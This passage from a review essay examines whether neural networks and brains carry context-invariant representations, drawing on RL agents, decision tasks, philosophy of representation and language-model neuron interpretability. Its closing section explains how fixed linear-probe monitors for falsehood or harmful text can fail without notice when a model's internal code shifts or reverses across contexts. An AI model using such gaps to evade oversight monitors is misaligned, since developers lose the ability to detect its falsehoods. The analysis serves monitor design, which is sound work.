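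Surviving for long in ForageWorld therefore seems to require memory but not a readable position, which helps only in large arenas. Even that benefit might not come from the position code itself. To test this, agents could be trained to predict something equally difficult but irrelevant to navigation. If they did as well as the standard agents, the extra feedback would explain the benefit.

The chance-level score also doesn't prove that the agents weren't tracking their position. The experimenters fitted each probe to the first three-quarters of an episode and tested it on the rest. A probe could therefore fail if an agent represented its position throughout but its code changed during the episode. In another comparison, removing about 90 per cent of the network's connections made position easier to read but left performance about the same.

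Hawes and Nolan's agents, by contrast, learned to encode their position in a readable form from reward alone, but they needed to know where they were to earn rewards when there was no cue. A lost ForageWorld agent can keep exploring until it sees food or water again, so reward may do less to make it encode position.

Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, removed the ability to hold a variable, rather than removing a goal that encouraged it. Their agents watched moving dots and had to choose when to respond and whether to answer "left" or "right". On each trial, some fraction of the dots moved together while the rest jumped to random places. Any single glimpse could mislead, so adding up the evidence over time helped. Monkeys appear to do this, and the running total is the tracked variable.

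An agent can also decide without a running total. Suppose successive glimpses give evidence of 0.3, −0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.6, where positive numbers favour "right". One agent adds them up and responds when the total reaches 1.4, so it answers "right" after the fourth glimpse. Another waits for a single glimpse that gives evidence of at least 1.5. It answers "right" after the fifth, without needing to remember the earlier ones.

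The standard agents had 128 LSTM units and answered correctly 93.3 per cent of the time. In about 73 per cent of these units, activity built up during a trial at a rate that depended on the strength of the motion, much as it does in some neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex. The researchers trained nine other agents with an ordinary layer in place of the LSTM. These agents learned faster, and their accuracy and response times depended on the difficulty of the motion in much the same way. But their activity changed abruptly just before they responded instead of building up, which suggests that they waited for one strong glimpse. (Each glimpse covered four video frames, so they did have a very short record of the past.)

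The task therefore doesn't require a running total. Having one makes an agent's internal activity more like a monkey's, even when its behaviour is already similar. Keeping a total might still improve accuracy a little, but the comparison isn't exact because the LSTM agents also had more connections.

An agent's accuracy did not reliably show whether it was combining glimpses. Wispinski and colleagues calculated that an ideal observer with only one glimpse would be right 80.3 per cent of the time, and they took higher scores as a sign that the LSTM agents combined several. But the agents without recurrence also scored above 80.3 per cent, probably because they could wait for an unusually clear glimpse. Recurrent units did not guarantee a running total either. Nine LSTM agents trained only on dots without noise scored no better on average than the one-glimpse observer.

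These agents also complicate the argument from M-Pong, which infers from similar behaviour that primates track the ball. In the dot task, agents behaved similarly but decided in different ways. Comparing the 200 errors in M-Pong gives better evidence than comparing accuracy and response times because it is more detailed, but a network could still produce a similar pattern of errors by another method. A more detailed comparison might also separate the two kinds of dot agents. The LSTM agents sometimes reversed their decisions during a trial, more often to correct a mistake than to make one. An agent that uses only its final glimpse should not show the same gradual changes.

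### Predicting unfamiliar systems

Holding a variable in a shared form might matter more when a network meets situations unlike those in its training. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. Each system's state x is three numbers that change over time according to fixed rules. The network receives ten numbers, X, made from those three:

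X = Rx + noise

R is a random rotation that spreads the three numbers over ten dimensions. The network has to predict the next X without receiving x or R as input. The rotation is a context because the correct prediction from the same ten numbers can differ between rotations.

The network has 500 recurrent units with fixed random connections. A trained layer, the bottleneck, condenses their outputs into a few numbers, and a linear readout turns these into a prediction. After training on three systems under many rotations, the network also predicted well under new rotations and for three new systems. Without the bottleneck, it fitted the training data but failed on both the new rotations and the new systems. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for this generalisation.

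However, removing the bottleneck makes the network less compressed and also removes the only layer trained by gradient descent, leaving just the readout to fit. A fairer comparison would keep a trained layer but give it 500 units. Rajpal and Goodman's results suggest that narrowness may not be the main factor. The best bottleneck had ten units, as many as the input, although the true state has only three numbers. Wider ones did only slightly worse.

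The network might also succeed on new systems without recovering anything specific to them. A smooth signal will usually change by about the same amount as it did in the previous step, which gives a simple rule:

next X ≈ 2 × (current X) − (previous X)

If one of the ten numbers has just gone from 4 to 5, the rule predicts 6. The rule works under every rotation and for any system that changes smoothly enough. A network using it would have to transmit all ten inputs, which could explain why ten units worked best.

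At this width, the bottleneck's activity also matched the true state most closely. But under any one rotation, the input also matches the true state, apart from the noise, because each of the state's three numbers is a weighted sum of the input's ten. As with the paddle in Breakout, the raw input would be a useful control.

The experiment shows that this design needs a trained layer between the random units and the readout. It doesn't show that generalising requires a compressed variable, a question Rajpal and Goodman leave open in their discussion. Their task also differs from tracking a hidden ball because the network receives new information about the state at every step. The network could not continue a sequence by feeding its own predictions back in, which is closer to what an M-Pong player has to do once the ball disappears.

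Rajpal and Goodman also investigated whether single units or the overall pattern carried the useful information. They summarised the bottleneck's activity by its three main directions, V, and calculated:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(unit i now; V next)

The first term is the information the pattern carries about its own next state. The sum is the total of what each recurrent unit carries about that next state. If the pattern carries 3 bits and each of two units carries 1 bit, Ψ is 1. If ten units each carry the same 1 bit, the sum counts it ten times and Ψ is −7.

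During training, Ψ first fell and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. Among networks whose patterns were equally predictable, those whose individual units carried less information made smaller errors. We would expect this if generalisation depended on a pattern spread over many units, but it is only a correlation.

Ψ fell and rose similarly in recordings from eight rats learning a maze. However, the bottleneck was part of the decoder that Rajpal and Goodman fitted to the recordings, so the result does not show that the rats' brains had one.

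The track agents that Hawes and Nolan trained relied on both a compact code and the many weaker patterns in their connections to generalise to unfamiliar speeds, so a compact code alone is not always enough.

### One picture, two kinds of network

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training often fails to produce shared variables even where they would help. Their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis is that a network trained towards a fixed goal tends to split one concept into disconnected pieces and use them in different contexts. They also propose that the pieces become entangled, so changing one thing alters others that should be independent of it.

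Using different units in different contexts can be appropriate. The networks described earlier with separate groups of units for two rules needed to act differently under each. Fracture means that a network does the same job in several places when it could have done it once. A network that draws a symmetrical face, for example, could calculate each pixel's distance from the vertical midline and use the same units for both halves. Changing one connection might then close both eyes, whereas if the network drew each half with separate units, the same kind of change might distort only one side.

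Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each draw a single image. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Drawing each unit's output as an image makes it easy to see what the unit contributes.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from 15 images and the site made new images by mutating the networks that generated them. Kumar and colleagues took the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They then trained networks with an equivalent structure, starting from random weights, to reproduce the same three images by gradient descent. The resulting images looked practically identical to the originals.

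The bred and trained networks had very different internal units. In the bred skull network, the early layers showed left-right symmetry, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained copy had an irregular patchwork in every layer before the output. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred networks, the skull opened its mouth or winked, and the apple's stem swung from side to side. Varying single weights in the trained copies mostly produced meaningless distortions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a case where two representations match on the observed data but differ under intervention.

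Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained networks might be orderly along directions that combine many units. They looked at the principal components of the networks' activity and varied many weights at once in random directions. The trained skull still looked disordered, while the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. The bred networks used unusual functions, such as sine waves, in their units, but networks built from standard units became just as disordered when the researchers trained them.

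Breeding may have given the Picbreeder networks an unfair advantage in the weight tests. The site made random changes to networks, and people kept the results they liked. Over many generations, this would favour networks in which a random change tends to produce another recognisable picture, which is almost exactly what the tests measure. Training on one fixed image does not select for that property. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, evolution towards a fixed target image produced larger, more complicated networks than the bred originals. This suggests the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

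Disordered activity may also be a poor guide to how a network computes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes experiments that tried to give different features the same role in a computation. The networks still represented the features differently, depending on properties such as each feature's complexity and when the network learned it. Learning order also matters in Kumar and colleagues' explanation. The skull's ancestors in Picbreeder were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later changes could build on that symmetry.

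Training on more data might also reduce fracture. Each network was trained on only one image, with no examples of a mouth opening or an eye closing. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might give a network a shared code for symmetry, but they doubt that this would help on subjects with few examples.

Their evidence from language models is mostly inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials. For three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 in all three trials. The later GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It might have learned one method of adding for all objects, or several separate methods that work well enough. Its answers alone do not show which, and GPT-3's error does not establish how that model represents addition either.

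The trained skull network shows that a network can draw a symmetrical picture without a shared code for symmetry. The claim that such a code helps generalisation, creativity and further learning is still mostly a prediction. The weight tests measure what happens after arbitrary changes, whereas training changes many weights together to reduce an error. A more direct test would train both skull networks to draw the same new expression and compare how many training steps each needs.

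## What the findings mean for the notion of a representation

We can say that the trained skull network split one concept into pieces only if we can tell whether two patterns of activity are one representation or two. The same problem comes up whenever a network uses different units for one variable in different contexts. The answer depends on what we require of a representation.

Researchers commonly expect a representation to meet some of four criteria: it carries information about something, the system uses it, it can be wrong, and it can stand in for something absent. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the concept in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, doubt that any one definition would satisfy everybody, including themselves. An engineer may call any function of the input a representation, while many philosophers reserve the word for states that affect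 behaviour. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which notion they used in their own thinking and which they used in their publications. Some visitors used a weaker notion in publications than in their thinking, and none used a stronger one.

### Four conditions and a code that changes with context

The six-unit network described earlier is a convenient test case. In context A, where the paddle has to go to the ball, units 1, 2 and 3 stand for a hidden ball on the left, in the middle and on the right. In context B, where the paddle has to go to the mirror position, units 4, 5 and 6 stand for these ball positions instead.

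Pohl and colleagues pair sensitivity, their measure of information, with this measure of fixed form:

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

where s is the feature of interest, r is the activity and n is some other feature, here the context. H(r | s) is how much the activity still varies once we know the ball's position, and I(n; r | s) is the part of that variation that the context explains. If both contexts are equally common, the scores are as follows.

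| What we treat as the vehicle | Sensitivity to the ball's position | Invariance to context |
|---|---|---|
| Units 1–3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All six units | 1 | 0 |
| The sum −x₁ + x₃ − x₄ + x₆ | 1 | Complete |

Units 1–3 identify the ball's position in context A and are silent in context B, so their sensitivity is a half. The six units together always identify it, but the pattern for each position changes completely with the context. The weighted sum depends only on the ball, but nothing in the network computes it, because the paddle goes to −x₁ + x₃ + x₄ − x₆, which is the required move. The network therefore uses a fixed code for the move, but the fixed code for the ball's position exists only in an experimenter's probe.

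Units with an invariance of zero may still count as a representation. Pohl and colleagues point out that a brain may represent a feature only when a task calls for it, and that activity carrying the feature only at those times may even be a sign that the brain uses it. Their example is number. Drugs that inactivate number-sensitive neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex stop the monkey from responding to how many items it sees, which is good evidence of use. But in one study of human brain scans, the number that a patch of cortex responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items, so the region may represent a blend of number and size. Both findings could be right if the neurons encode the blend most of the time and number alone when number matters.

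Whether a network uses a representation also depends on context. Silencing units 1–3 ruins the network's play in context A but has no effect in context B. It would be unreasonable to require a representation to affect behavior in every context, since even an ordinary memory of a ball does nothing when no ball is in play. There is less reason to call the rule-selective units that AlKhamissi and colleagues removed representations, because removing them had hardly any effect and nobody found a context in which the agent relied on them.

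To call neural activity mistaken, we have to know what it normally does for the person or animal, as well as what information it carries. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person reaches to the wrong side of an object, even though their visual system carries as much information about its location as before. Experiments on rats provide evidence of what place cells do, which are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. When researchers stimulated cells for a place where the rat had previously found a reward, the rat behaved as if it were there.

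In the six-unit network, suppose the ball is on the left in context A and a fault turns on unit 3 instead of unit 1. The paddle goes right, just as it would for a ball on the right, so we can reasonably say that the network misrepresents the ball. A fault that turns on unit 1 in context B is harder to describe. Unit 1 always pushes the paddle left, but in context B a ball on the left calls for a move to the right. It therefore seems better to say that unit 1 means "the ball is on the left" only in context A, and that its activity in context B is just interference rather than a misrepresentation of the ball.

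### What has to stay the same

If we identify representations by their units, the six-unit network has two representations of the ball, one for each context. Identifying them by subspace also gives two, because activity varies along different directions in the two contexts. If we pair up the units and replace each pair with its sum and difference, every unit becomes active in both contexts, and the two criteria give different results. The subspace criterion is better in that case, since its result doesn't depend on how the network spreads its activity over units.

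Neither works well for codes that move from unit to unit during a trial. If the whole sequence recurs on every trial, we can treat the trajectory as the vehicle of a single representation that unfolds over time.

We could also group units by their effect on behaviour and ignore the form of their activity. Units 1 and 4 are both active when the ball is on the left, but unit 1 sends the paddle left and unit 4 sends it right. Unit 6, which is active when the ball is on the right in context B, has the same effect as unit 1. Grouping by effect therefore puts unit 1 with unit 6, even though the information it carries would put it with unit 4. We also can't tell from effect alone what the activity is about, as with the agent whose activity was almost the same while it tracked a circle and while it balanced a pole.

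Baker and colleagues describe a more direct test of effect, called neural stitching. Researchers feed activity from one network into the later layers of another, and if performance hardly drops, they conclude that the two networks have compatible representations. An experimenter could do the same between two contexts of a single network. In the six-unit network, moving the pattern for "left" from context A into a trial in context B would move the paddle left when context B's rule required right. The paddle would still follow context A's rule because this network never stores the ball's position separately from the rule.

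### Vehicles that share every neuron

The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that different parts or stages of a system carry different contents, and that the causal steps between them match the steps of an algorithm. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, argues that this account fails for the prefrontal cortex.

The main evidence is a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues. Monkeys saw moving dots whose main direction and main colour varied. A cue told them which of the two to judge, and they answered by looking left or right. Most of the recorded neurons responded to a mixture of movement, colour, cue and choice. Movement and colour both affected the population's activity under either cue, but only the cued feature pushed that activity along the direction that corresponded to the choice.

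A recurrent network trained on the task behaved similarly. It had two lines of attracting states, one for each context. In the movement context, a brief pulse of colour pushed the activity off the line, but the activity then returned to where it had been. A pulse of movement left it at a new place on the line, closer to a choice. Mante and colleagues concluded that the network "effectively implements two dynamical systems, one for each context".

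Burnston proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if changing each content affects the system's dynamics differently, and if those effects enable the system to do its task. Such vehicles can share every neuron. In the six-unit network, moving the ball and changing the rule affect the activity differently, and correct play depends on both effects. The network therefore has one vehicle for the ball's position and another for the rule, even though different units encode the position under each rule. Replacing the units with their sums and differences does not change this result, which is an advantage over counting units.

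The proposal is less helpful for deciding whether the ball's position has one vehicle or two. It has one if we list "the ball's position" as a single variable, but two if we list "position under rule A" and "position under rule B", since each has its own effect on the dynamics. Burnston accepts that we can only attribute representations relative to a task, but here two accurate descriptions of the same task give different numbers of vehicles.

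Burnston's argument against dividing a population into parts also has a weakness. It relies on principal component analysis describing every state in terms of the whole population, but the method would do that for any network. Exactly one of the six units is on at any time, so their activity varies equally in every direction available to it. The choice of components is then arbitrary, and a typical result would blend the two groups of units, although ablation would still separate them. The networks trained on 20 tasks did develop separate groups for two contexts much like those in the monkeys' task, so researchers have to check for parts in each system.

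Burnston also describes how Rich and Wallis recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in valuing options, while monkeys chose between two pictures with different rewards. During a single choice, the decoded activity alternated between the values of the two pictures, switching more often when the values were close. It never indicated a picture that was not on offer. The pattern for an option could therefore disappear and return within a trial. Under a criterion that required continuous activity, each return would be a new representation, which seems excessive if the pattern has the same form and effect each time.

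### The case for doing without representations

Some researchers would drop the notion of a representation altogether. In the early 1990s, Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that used the world "as its own best model", with sensor signals directly driving their behaviour. The philosopher Tim van Gelder compared cognition to the governor of a steam engine, in which two weighted arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The arms' angle and the engine's speed continuously influence each other, and van Gelder saw no need to add that one represents the other.

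The angle of the governor's arms carries information about the engine's speed, and the governor uses that information, so the angle meets the two easiest conditions for being a representation. But it cannot stand in for an absent engine, because the arms drop when the engine stops.

Enactivists understand cognition as an organism's activity in its environment. According to Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, radical enactivists such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that some cognition has content but deny that this content is in things inside the organism.

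Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) make a different argument, inspired by large neural networks, in *Direct-fit to nature*. They propose that brains and artificial networks fit enormous numbers of connections to enormous numbers of examples, without learning the rules that produced the examples. Suppose the examples lie on a parabola. A model that finds the formula can predict far outside their range, whereas a direct fit can only interpolate between them. With enough varied examples, most new cases fall within the range, so the system can handle them by interpolation.

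Hasson and colleagues' examples include FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters, trained on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. It converts each photograph into 128 numbers that are similar for photographs of the same person. They warn against treating the structure of these numbers as a property of the network, because it mostly reflects the structure of the faces in the training data.

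These findings don't rule out every kind of internal representation. The 128 numbers carry information about a person's identity, change little between photographs of the same person, and determine the network's answer, so they would count as a representation for Pohl and colleagues. But they don't correspond to a short list of features that a person could name. An M-Pong network that interpolated between practised shots would also have to store some information between the time the ball vanished and the time it arrived.

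Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, reaches the opposite conclusion about similar networks. Poldrack's example is a greyscale photograph with about 1.5 million pixels. Each pixel can be any of 256 shades, so there are far more possible photographs of that size than atoms in the universe, and no system could memorise the right response to each one. Poldrack infers that any system that behaves adaptively must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world.

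Such a system must exploit the world's structure, but some of that structure can be in its wiring instead of its activity. The image networks that Poldrack discusses apply the same weights across the whole image. This builds in the fact that a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right, so no unit has to represent it.

### Absent and abstract things

The best-known reply to the sceptics is that they picked easy tasks. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, accepted that robots like Brooks's could manage without representations, but pointed out that their surroundings constantly supplied the signals they needed. They called tasks that concern absent or abstract things "representation-hungry". Absent things send no signals, and the signals from things grouped by an abstract property, such as belonging to the pope, are too varied to share a simple physical property.

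In one of their examples, a macaque avoids fights with another that it has seen grooming a high-ranking female, because she may join in on the other's side. It still avoids them long after the grooming has stopped, so something about the event seems to have stayed with the animal. Like the grooming, the hidden ball in M-Pong is no longer visible.

By a definition that Clark and Toribio borrowed from the philosopher John Haugeland, a system represents if it coordinates its behaviour with things that are not reliably present, uses an internal stand-in to do so, and the stand-in is part of a general scheme. The six-unit network clearly meets the first two requirements. Whether it meets the third depends on how general a scheme has to be, since each group of three units covers every position of the ball but only one context. Clark and Toribio would probably not insist on a yes or no, because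 they concluded that representation comes in many degrees and types. They wanted their opponents to explain these tasks without representation, but did not claim that representation was logically necessary for them.

Facchin argues that the challenge depends on the false assumption that when a thing is absent or abstract, the surroundings generally don't provide information about it. A first-time visitor to Milan can get from the airport to the cathedral by following signs and asking people. Bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make. Some wasps mark places they have visited with chemicals, and robots without memory have solved mazes by using their position relative to the walls as a record of what they had seen. The paddle that begins to move as soon as a block vanishes works the same way as these robots.

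Facchin's example for abstract things is a network that learned to tell underwater mines from rocks by their echoes. It had no layer between input and output, so it had nowhere to form an internal pattern. But such a network can only compute weighted sums of its input. Its success suggests that the two kinds of echo differed in a fairly simple way that people had not noticed, which would make the task less abstract than it looked.

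Facchin claims only that this challenge does not undermine anti-representationalism, not that anti-representationalism is true. Facchin's argument concerns usual surroundings, but experimenters can build unusual ones. When the screen is blank and the paddle is frozen, the counting argument implies that there must be some difference inside the network. A sceptic can accept this difference and deny that it is a representation, but then has to explain which of the four conditions it fails.

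Facchin also points out that many representationalists consider even ordinary vision ambiguous, because a sphere casts the same image on the retina as one twice as large and twice as far away. On their view, seeing is already representation-hungry, so anyone who has explained a visually guided action without representations has met the challenge. This argument works only against people who hold that view of vision. Others can consistently think that we need a representation to act on a ball only when we can't see it.

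### Only a useful description?

On a deflationary view, "representation" is a label that helps researchers describe a system, and there is no further fact about whether the system has representations. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, take this view of embeddings, the lists of numbers that engineers extract from a layer of a network to use in other tasks. They call embeddings "representations for the scientist", partly because nobody can recover the original input exactly from an embedding. That standard is too high, since a street map represents a city even though nobody can reconstruct the city from it.

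Baker and colleagues are more mildly deflationary. Because different notions of representation suit different research goals, they see little point in asking which one is correct. But they think we can still ask whether a brain really has the structure that a particular theory attributes to it.

Experiments can answer that question. In one of Allchin's tasks, a probe could read the hidden state from all five agents, so "the agent represents the hidden state" would be an equally convenient description of each. But in two of them, edits to that state had no more effect than random edits, a difference the description missed. Recordings can also reveal a bad description. Burnston describes cells in the orbitofrontal cortex that seemed to represent the value of the option a monkey had chosen, but that relationship disappeared when Hunt and colleagues accounted for how fast activity rose in the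 whole population.

A deflationist can reply that these are facts about causes, and that saying what a cause is about still takes interpretation. In the standard example, researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers a strike, yet they still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving objects. In some studies, frogs also struck at cardboard cutouts with the shape and movement of worms. Those strikes were errors if the brain area represents food, but not if it represents small moving objects. Silencing the area would not settle the disagreement, because the frog would stop striking in either case.

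Researchers can resolve some of these ambiguities by adding a context. In the paddle game, for example, only context B can show whether a unit encodes the ball's position or the required move. Interventions can therefore rule out many descriptions, though sometimes more than one will remain.

### Neurons as units of description

A similar dispute is under way about the "neurons" in large language models. These are the hidden units in the parts of the model that process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons in these models seldom seemed to correspond to clean features. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features in overlapping combinations. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the features, and studied that model instead.

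*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs had a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job.

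In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. When they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons at each step in the model they tested for sparsity, its prediction loss rose by just 2.9 per cent.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss and repeated the test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent as the models got larger. But the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A full explanation of one prediction may therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a clear job.

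The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one purpose of this research is to anticipate trouble in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that does one thing in ordinary text could do something else in a rare context that the audit did not include.

Shone and Dunlap found further evidence for treating neurons as units of description. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most of a model's layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

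Even if Cammarata is right that each neuron has one job, it doesn't follow that each variable has its own neuron. Each of the six units in the paddle network has a single job. Unit 1, for example, indicates a ball on the left in context A. Yet no unit encodes the ball's position in both contexts. The findings about sparsity are compatible with the same arrangement in language models, since different tokens can activate different neurons. A researcher might understand every neuron in a model and still need to work out which ones carry a given variable at a given moment.

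### A monitor with one fixed probe

This matters for developers who want to monitor a model from its internal activity. A simple monitor uses one linear probe, fitted to labelled examples of, say, false statements, and raises an alarm when the probe's output passes a threshold. The probe's weights stay the same whatever the model is doing.

Suppose we fit such a probe to the six-unit network in context A, and want the alarm to go off whenever the ball is on the left. In context B the probe always outputs zero, the same as for a ball in the middle in context A, so the alarm never sounds and the output looks normal. If the code instead reversed its sign in context B, the alarm would go off there for balls on the right.

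*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports reversals of this sort, in which information that a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, or vice versa. The reversals occurred in several model families and at different layers. They affected information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of generic information mostly stayed the same. A developer who tested a probe late in a conversation using only general-knowledge questions might therefore not notice that it failed on the subject under discussion.

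The model's code for truth may not have changed. The direction might always have represented something like "true as far as this conversation goes", which matches ordinary truth until a conversation departs from it, just as redness matched ripeness in the earlier apple example. The result is equally bad either way for a monitor meant to detect real falsehoods.

Fitting the probe to examples from many contexts helps if the code only moves to other units, but a single linear probe cannot handle a code that reverses its sign. A developer could fit a separate probe for each context and raise an alarm if any of them fires, but this would cause more false alarms. Ten independent probes that each give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time would produce at least one about 9.6 per cent of the time. Neither method covers a context that nobody thought of. The developer can estimate that risk by leaving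 one kind of context out when fitting the probe and then testing the probe on that kind.

Single neurons are an alternative to fitted probes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This method needs no labels, but a monitor that relied on a few neurons would miss a concept if the model expressed it through other neurons in a new context.

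A developer can also test whether the model uses the probe's direction by pushing the model's activity along it. But in the study of conversations, the same push could have very different effects at different points, so the developer would have to repeat the test in the situations where the monitor will run.
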